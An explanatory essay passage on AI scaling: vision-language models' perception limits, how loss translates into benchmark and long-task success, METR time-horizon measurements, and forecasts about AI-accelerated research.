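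Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, looked for pairs of images that CLIP represents almost identically (cosine similarity above 0.95) but that DINOv2, an encoder trained without captions, represents quite differently. They used 150 such pairs to build a test called MMVP, with questions such as whether a dog faces left or right. A model has to answer correctly for both images in a pair, so guessing gives 25 percent. People answered 95.7 percent of the individual questions correctly. Only GPT-4V and Gemini scored above 25 percent, and GPT-4V was still more than 50 points behind people. A model that can't tell two images apart will tend to give the same answer to both and fail the pair, which would explain scores below chance.

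Larger encoders did not reliably help. Tong and colleagues sorted the failures into nine kinds and tested CLIP-style encoders with 0.4 to 5 billion parameters on 15 pairs of each kind. The largest encoder got 10 of the 15 pairs about an object's state or condition right, compared with 3 for the original CLIP, but both got only 2 of 15 right on orientation. An encoder with just under a billion parameters had the best average, 39 percent, so training data and method may matter more than size.

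These results don't show how often the encoder causes errors, because Tong and colleagues chose images that CLIP confuses. They also compared one summary vector per image, while a language model usually receives a vector for each patch, and these vectors may contain details that the summary lacks.

Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, compared encoders directly with the full models built on them. In one task, a dot marks a point in one photograph and four lettered dots mark points in another, and the model has to choose the matching point. To get an answer from the encoder alone, the researchers compared its patch vectors at the dots and chose the most similar. They also tested the full model with a blank image. These are the results with DINOv2 as the encoder:

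| Task | Guessing | Encoder alone | Full model | Full model, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match a point in two photographs of one scene | 25% | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% |
| Match the same part of two similar objects | 25% | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% |
| Match parts with the same function | 25% | 41.1% | 15.5% | 15.4% |
| Choose the nearer of two objects | 50% | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Choose the painting in the same style | 50% | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% |
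| Find the object that differs from the others | 25–33% | 59.8% | 31.5% | 31.1% |

On four of the six tasks, the full model did little or no better with the picture than without it. Fu and colleagues traced the visual information through the model on four tasks and found that it survived the connector and most of the language model's layers, but the language model failed to use it.

The comparison somewhat favours the encoder. The researchers gave it the positions of the dots and a rule for comparing them, and they trained an extra network for the depth task, whereas the full model had to find the dots and letters itself. But adding learned vectors to the prompt, which could have made the task clearer, helped little, while training each part in turn on 5,000 examples helped more. With the same number of adjustable parameters, changing the language model raised accuracy on most tasks more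 than changing the encoder or the connector, and the model's attention to the dots increased.

*Response Wide Shut?* (2025) measured the loss at each stage using probes, small classifiers trained to read an answer from a model's internal vectors. On photographs of common objects, these were the percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Encoder | After the connector | After the language model | Written answer |
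|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 57.6 | 38.0 |
| InstructBLIP | 98.0 | 98.6 | 95.0 | 70.0 |

InstructBLIP lost most of its accuracy in the last step, when it turned its internal representation into a written answer. Using a larger language model did not solve the problem. On spatial questions, however, the encoders represented the arrangement of objects poorly, so a better language model would have had little spatial information to use.

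Later work also finds that models leave usable detail unused. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu et al. (2026) raised the accuracy of several model families without training by highlighting the image regions that the models' deeper layers had already identified as evidence. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) reports that models do better with shapes that have names than with shapes that don't, although probes find enough information about both. A model can match named shapes by name, but it has to compare unnamed ones visually.

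A model may also recognise what is in a picture too late to recall facts about it. In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues report that many vision-language models recall facts less well from pictures than their underlying language models do from text. As with John's mother and her profession, the model has to identify the person or object before it can recall the fact. If it identifies them only in a late layer, it has few layers left for recall.

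A good language model can also make up for a weak image encoder. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues limited how much information image patches could draw from one another, and the language model largely compensated. The weakest part of the system therefore varies with the task and the model.

### Can a model represent more than captions say?

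Mohsin and colleagues argue that training on captions sets a hard limit. Their Proposition 5 concerns an encoder and connector trained only on pairs of images and captions:

I(R; P) ≤ I(C; P)

Here I is mutual information, R is the model's representation, P is a visual property such as three-dimensional layout, and C is what the captions say. The proposition implies that a model can't represent a visual property better than the captions describe it.

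They give no proof, and the bound does not follow from the data-processing inequality, the usual basis for such bounds. The inequality states that processing data cannot add information about their source. The bound would follow if the model computed R from the caption, but it computes R from the image X, so the inequality gives only I(R; P) ≤ I(X; P). Captions influence the model's parameters during training, but they don't limit the information in a new image.

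A model trained on captions can retain visual information that the captions omit. Suppose half of all pictures show a dog facing left, half show a dog facing right, and every caption is "a dog", so the captions contain no information about direction. If the encoder and connector preserve every pixel and the language model always writes "a dog", its loss on the captions is zero. Further training then changes nothing, and the representation still contains the full bit of information about direction.

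Real encoders also seem to represent more than captions describe. CLIP learned from captions, which rarely specify which points in two photographs correspond. Yet matching points using only CLIP's features gave the correct answer to 53 percent of Fu and colleagues' questions about photographs of the same scene, about twice the rate expected from guessing.

Mohsin and colleagues reply to the objection that a model that only writes text needs only the information in captions. They point out that predicting which face of an object will be visible after a quarter turn requires a representation of its shape. That is true, but it doesn't show that the model lacks such a representation. They reach that conclusion only by assuming Proposition 5.

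Even when a model has such information, training on captions gives very little reward for using it. Suppose captions have ten tokens and one caption in 1,000 mentions which way a dog faces. Getting the direction right instead of guessing would lower the average loss by only about 0.00007 nats per token. Ordinary text gives a similarly weak reward for rare calculations. Training on questions about direction would directly reward correct answers, so changing the training data can loosen this limit.

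*Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) tested models on well-known optical illusions altered so that the right answer changed. Many models kept giving the old answer. Weak rewards for visual detail may help explain this. The paper suggests several possible causes, including reliance on familiar text, low image resolution and training that never required the answer to change with the picture.

### Rare concepts in image data

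Some concepts are hard for models because few training images show them. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024), Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues counted how often 4,029 concepts appeared in five datasets of images and captions. They counted an example only if the caption mentioned the concept and an image-tagging model also found it in the picture. They compared these counts with the performance of 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators.

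Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of images of the concept. For example, if each tenfold increase added 10 points, going from 40 to 60 percent would take 100 times as many images. Recall of facts from text follows a similar pattern, rising slowly as more documents mention them.

One possible explanation was that common concepts had more training images resembling the test images. Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million most similar images from a dataset of 200 million and trained again, but the relationship remained. It also held for synthetic images and captions.

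But the study compares different concepts, and rare ones may be harder for other reasons. A rare bird species, for instance, may look much more like its relatives than a dog looks like a car. The results therefore don't establish how much accuracy would rise if developers collected more images of one concept. Collecting them would at least be cheaper than enlarging the whole dataset, which would have to grow tenfold to supply ten times as many examples at the same frequency.

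Captions that don't match their pictures also reduce the value of training data, but Mohsin and colleagues are wrong to claim that this noise builds up as the dataset grows. Their formula for the noise is

1 − (1 − p)^n

where p is the share of mismatched pairs and n is the number of pairs. This is the probability that the dataset contains at least one mismatch. If p is 1 percent, it reaches 99.996 percent for 1,000 pairs, but the expected share of mismatched pairs is still 1 percent, however large the dataset.

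### Training on text and images together

A model can process images without a separately trained encoder. In an early-fusion model, image patches pass through a simple matrix into the same transformer as the text. For *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) trained 457 models on text and images from the start, some with early fusion and some with a separate encoder. Total loss fell at almost the same rate in both designs, with a compute exponent of 0.049, but early-fusion models needed fewer parameters.

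They also fitted Hoffmann and colleagues' formula to the early-fusion models' loss on three kinds of data:

| Data | Parameter exponent | Data exponent | Irreducible loss | Compute exponent for total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.308 | 0.338 | 2.22 | 0.042 |
| Images with captions | 0.311 | 0.339 | 1.57 | 0.061 |
| Documents mixing text and images | 0.297 | 0.338 | 1.97 | 0.046 |

Captions look much easier to improve on than plain text in the last column, probably mostly because their irreducible loss is lower. The parameter and data exponents are nearly the same for all three, and imply that halving the excess loss takes 72 to 80 times the compute. Adding images therefore does not avoid the diminishing returns found with text, at least for models of up to 4 billion parameters. These losses measure how well a model predicts text, so a lower loss does not guarantee that it reads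 images more accurately.

In Proposition 7, Mohsin and colleagues write the loss of a combined model as a weighted sum of its text and vision losses plus an interaction term. They claim the combined scaling exponent must lie between those for text and vision, which is true without the interaction term but not always with it. For example, if the text and vision losses both fall as N^-0.3 and a positive interaction term falls as N^-0.6, the total falls faster than either loss alone.

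Text and images could still compete for a model's finite storage. Shukor and colleagues found indirect evidence of this. Their mixture-of-experts models had a lower loss than ordinary models with the same inference compute, and the experts tended to specialise in text or images, especially in the first and last layers. This suggests that each kind of input benefits from some parameters of its own. But the experts also added parameters, which could explain the gain without any competition. Reserving some experts for text and others for images worked less well than letting the model learn which experts should handle each token.

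A more direct test would be to train two models of the same size on the same text, adding images to the training data of only one. If the model trained with images predicted text worse, and the gap shrank in larger models, that would be good evidence that images and text compete for capacity.

### Perception in 2026 models

Vision-language models still fail some visual tests that need little language. *VLMs Need Words* cites work by Chen and colleagues (2026) in which models could not solve basic visual discrimination tasks that three-year-olds find easy. High scores on ARC-AGI-2 are weak evidence of visual ability, because language models usually receive the puzzles as grids of numbers instead of pictures.

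People scored 95.7 percent on MMVP, which is a useful reference point, but the model scores published with that figure date from 2023 and 2024, so they don't show how far behind people the best current models are. A fair comparison would test people and current models on the same new images. It would also include blank images, to measure how many questions the models could answer correctly without seeing the picture.

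Researchers are still trying to locate the remaining failures. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) probes 14 encoders, including those of Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma4 31B, for the three-dimensional information that models miss. To check that a probe has found something, the researchers compare its score with those of 1,000 probes trained on shuffled answers. They caution that a low score doesn't prove the information is missing, because their main probes average the features over the image, which can hide where things are.

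## When returns flatten and when they do not

For both text and images, the scaling law can show which resource is worth adding next. Returns flatten sooner if all the extra compute goes into a resource that is already plentiful than if it goes into the one in short supply.

### One resource held fixed

Suppose a developer has only Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens and spends all further compute on parameters. On the constants of Hoffmann and colleagues, Chinchilla's parameter term is 0.083 nats, so even a model of unlimited size could lower the loss by no more than that. The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues gives nearly the same limit, 0.077. The table uses the Hoffmann constants and gives the total fall in loss, in nats, from Chinchilla's level:

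| Training compute, compared with Chinchilla | More parameters only | More text only | Both in equal proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.045 | 0.078 | 0.072 |
| 100 times | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.123 |
| 1,000 times | 0.076 | 0.140 | 0.159 |
| No limit | 0.083 | 0.163 | 0.247 |

If a developer adds only parameters, the loss levels off at 1.85, although more text would lower it by up to another 0.16. To find out whether a flat curve has reached the irreducible loss, the developer can add more of the resource that was held fixed and see whether the loss starts falling again.

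The best use of the next unit of compute follows from the slopes of the two terms. Adding one percent to the parameters lowers the loss by about 0.01 × aA/N^a, and adding one percent to the text lowers it by about 0.01 × bB/D^b. Training compute is 6ND, so both additions cost the same. The developer should therefore add whichever gives the larger gain until

aA/N^a = bB/D^b

and then increase both so that the two sides stay equal. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the original constants (with b before rounding) put the switch from text to parameters at about 5 trillion tokens, and the refit puts it at 1.1 trillion.

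A developer who has run out of text cannot keep the two sides equal. The first tenfold increase in parameters then lowers the loss by 0.045 nats, and the next by only 0.021. Compute may then be more useful for further passes over the same text, reinforcement learning or longer reasoning, but the formula covers none of these.

### From loss to test scores

Few people care about nats. They care whether a model answers a question correctly, and the conversion from loss to correct answers is far from a straight line. If a correct answer has k tokens and the model's average loss on them is l, the probability that it writes exactly that answer is e^(-kl). In this example, each row halves the loss on the answer:

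| Loss per token of the answer | Correct, one-token answer | Correct, ten-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 45% | 0.03% |
| 0.4 | 67% | 2% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 14% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 61% |
| 0.025 | 98% | 78% |

On one-token answers, each halving raises the score less than the one before. On ten-token answers, the score hardly moves at first, then rises by more than 20 points twice in a row, and slows again as it nears 100 percent. A test can therefore fail to show real progress when it is too hard for the models or when they already score near 100 percent.

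In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues used this kind of reasoning to challenge reports that abilities appear suddenly in large models. They argued that many of the jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring and that a score with partial credit would rise smoothly. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of what small training runs can predict, well-chosen scores reduce the irregularity but do not eliminate it. Even where the argument holds, the jump matters to anyone who needs a fully correct answer, since a program with one wrong token, for example, may not run.

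Predicting a model's score on a particular task from its loss is difficult. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined published data and found that only 39 percent of cases closely fit a linear scaling law after a suitable transformation. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. On some tasks, performance levels off or gets worse as models grow larger.

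Average loss can be a poor guide to task performance, partly because it counts every token equally, while a task may depend on a few rare ones. Training text also matters. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) reports that models trained with equal compute on different text got different scores on HellaSwag and BBH, two common benchmarks. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites a result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) in which loss tracked ability across changes in size, architecture and tokenizer, provided the training data stayed the same. Loss is therefore a reasonable guide within one developer's series of models, but a poor one for comparing models from different developers.

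Losses on individual tokens also help predict task accuracy. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a network to make predictions from them, and across 66 tasks these were on average 44 percent better than those of the usual S-shaped formula based on average loss.

### Long tasks and small errors

The conversion is steepest for long tasks. If a task has n steps, each step is right with probability p independently of the others, and one mistake ruins the result, the chance of success is p^n. The length at which a model succeeds half of the time is then

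n = ln 0.5 / ln p

which gives 69 steps for an accuracy of 99 percent, 693 for 99.9 percent and 6,931 for 99.99 percent. On a test of single steps, the last of these improvements would add only 0.09 points.

Yann LeCun used the same formula in 2023 to argue that models that write one token at a time are doomed because their errors accumulate. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) reversed this argument in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. A short benchmark can make progress seem to be ending while the length of task a model can complete is still growing fast, and they suggest that task length is closer to what people pay for.

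Compounding makes each reduction in the error rate more valuable, but it does not reduce the compute required to achieve it. When errors are rare, n is about 0.69/(1 - p), so doubling the length requires halving the error rate. If halving the error rate takes 50 times the compute, so does doubling the length.

Sinha and colleagues tested how well models of different sizes carry out a long task that requires neither knowledge nor planning. The prompt contained a dictionary that assigned a number from -99 to 99 to each of many five-letter words. Each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. They compared models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and all but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. After 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, was still right less than half the time. Larger models stayed accurate for considerably more turns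 than smaller ones, and the gains did not appear to diminish, but Sinha and colleagues had at most four sizes per family and chose not to fit a scaling law.

These results conflict with a constant error rate. An even chance at 15 turns corresponds to an accuracy of 95.5 percent per turn, well below the first-turn score, so accuracy must have fallen. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns. When the record contained no errors, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, which is the familiar damage from long inputs. Models with more than 200 billion parameters showed almost none of this decline. Putting wrong totals into the record lowered accuracy at turn 100 further, and more errors lowered it more. Larger models were no more resistant to this effect. A likely reason for it is that training on text teaches a model to continue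 in the manner of what came before, and a record full of mistakes is most plausibly followed by another mistake.

Qwen3 models that reason before answering kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier total was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to the earlier answers. Deleting the record of earlier answers also helped models without reasoning, but asking them to check their own work did not fully solve the problem.

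In a last test, the models had to add up as many numbers as they could in a single turn. Without a chain of thought, even models with up to a trillion parameters failed beyond about six. The table gives the longest list that some reasoning models of 2025 added correctly at least 80 percent of the time, and the accuracy per step that this would imply if errors were independent:

| Model | Steps | Implied accuracy per step |
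|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

The first and last models differ by less than a fifth of a percentage point, but the first can handle a list 18 times as long. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that addition is an easy case, because a model can add parts of the list separately and combine the sums. Their task also differs from real work, where there are many possible actions and often more than one good plan.

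### Where the steps are not independent

Long tasks are harder than the formula predicts when one error leads to others, and easier when the model can recover from its errors. A model that makes a mistake in 1 percent of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten of them gets as far as one that makes a mistake in 0.1 percent and repairs none. How much this helps depends on whether mistakes can be undone. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that very few of the tasks in the best-known test of task length penalize mistakes.

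Steps also differ in difficulty. If a model can't do one step of a 100-step task, its accuracy on the other 99 hardly matters. Across many tasks, this variation makes success rates fall more slowly with task length than the formula predicts, because the long tasks a model completes tend to be the ones without such a step.

OpenAI's internal figures fit this pattern. *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 update, estimates that the company's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. If errors occurred at a constant rate per hour, doubling the task length would square the success rate, so 46 percent would fall to 21. The success rate also varied by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

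### The record

The best-known test of task length comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. It times people on software tasks and has models attempt the same ones. METR then fits an S-curve that predicts a model's success from the logarithm of the human time (Epoch AI, *METR Time Horizons*). The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts 50 percent success. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists time horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

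This series does not appear to plateau, but its upper end is very uncertain. The 95 percent range for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving few that could establish an upper limit. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. By May 2026, METR described measurements of horizons above 16 hours as unreliable.

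The growth rate is more certain than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for the uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. One possible bias that remains unchecked is that METR used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

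Equal steps on METR's chart differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans need. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Much of the distance between GPT-4 and o1 lies in that easier range, while the more recent growth lies outside it.

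Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number, so it does not depend on a single set of tasks. The leading score rose from 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) to 167 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra), or about 16 points a year. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes the steps since GPT-4 as quicker but smaller, with a typical model leading for only seven weeks. Late in 2026, PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* put Claude Fable 5.2 first on a different composite, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, with a score of 65.

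Whether a steady rise in such an index counts as diminishing returns depends on the unit. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam gives a rule of thumb that a five-point gain on Epoch AI's index goes with a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete with 80 percent success. The 17 points gained in 13 months would then mean tasks about ten times as long. But training compute has been growing about fourfold a year, so gaining the same number of points still takes several times as much compute each year as the year before.

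### Harder to check, harder to improve

METR's tasks have answers that a program can score, which probably makes the models look more capable than they are. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next set of results that November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, the new set has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities continued to grow exponentially, but judgement lagged behind. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

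Naam makes a similar case from company data. He calculates that AI agents reach 80 percent success on real research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on the benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. The OpenAI figure would be lower if he had not raised it to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests. Some of this gap is expected, because METR's times are those of a competent programmer new to the problem, and an expert in the field might work up to ten times as fast.

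However, a gap in level does not imply slower growth. Between March and October 2026, the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks of two to four hours and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. If failures occur at a constant rate per hour within each group, that rate roughly halved in seven months in both groups, which is equivalent to doubling the length of task the agents can complete at a given success rate. METR originally measured the same pace for 2019 to 2025. Newer benchmark data suggest a doubling about every four months, so Naam is right that forecasts built on those data ran ahead of practice, but performance on real work still improved. These are OpenAI's own estimates, and the mix of tasks that researchers give agents may have changed over that period.

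### More compute or better methods

Scaling laws describe how much models improve with more compute when the method stays the same. Developers keep changing the method, so the record of past progress combines gains from compute with gains from new methods.

Chinchilla's division of compute between parameters and text is an example of a better method. Matching Chinchilla's loss with Gopher's proportions would have taken about two to four times the compute, depending on which constants one uses. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that improvements of all kinds had been halving the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction a year.

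A rough calculation suggests that growth in compute and efficiency does not explain how fast task length has grown. Suppose that errors per step fall in proportion to the excess loss, so that halving them takes 50 to 100 times the compute. With compute growing fourfold a year, task length would double about every three years. Counting the efficiency gains estimated by Epoch AI as extra compute shortens the doubling time to between one and a half and two years, still several times longer than the seven months METR found. Either errors on these tasks fall much faster than the excess loss, or most of the growth came from things outside the scaling law, such as reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better tools.

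The releases of 2025 support the second explanation. GPT-5 reportedly took less training compute than its much larger predecessor, GPT-4.5. In October, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, noted that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions, had risen from about 5 to 25 percent since the start of the year, largely without larger training runs. They infer that more such improvements remain to be found. They may be right, but a method can also provide only a one-time gain. When reinforcement learning uses 1 percent as much compute as the main training run, a developer can increase that compute a hundredfold while only doubling the total. After that, compute for reinforcement learning can grow no faster than the budget.

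The most striking recent evidence concerns Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and reported on November 5, 2026. As The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* relates, Anthropic's version of the Capabilities Index had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to the company's use of its own AI in research, and that its overall range, 1.3 to 3 times, was wider. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

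If this is right, returns at one leading developer were growing without any unusual increase in compute. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind the 80 percent, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. The index also covers work that is easy to score. Naam notes that part of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

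### Forecasts

Those who expect slowing mostly point to inputs that cannot keep multiplying. Toby Ord, who estimated the high cost of scaling reinforcement learning, expects appreciable slowing from 2027. Naam relies instead on the company data. He says the length of task that AI could handle at OpenAI with 80 percent success grew far more slowly from June to October than forecasters had projected.

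Others shortened their forecasts after METR's report. *Quickly, There's No Time* reviews these reactions, including those of the AI Futures Project, whose *AI 2027* scenario Naam criticises, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who predicts very rapid progress very soon. The blogger thezvi, who wrote the review, puts the chance of a system that fully automates AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent and thinks some people are overreacting. OpenAI's target date for building an AI researcher is March 2028.

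The two camps disagree mainly about whether AI can speed up research faster than research gets harder. Suppose each new generation of models makes research 1.5 times as fast. If the next generation needs 1.3 times as much research as the last, it takes 87 percent as long to arrive, and progress accelerates. If it needs 1.7 times as much, it takes 13 percent longer, and progress slows even though AI is helping more than ever. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that METR found no strong diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, among other parts.
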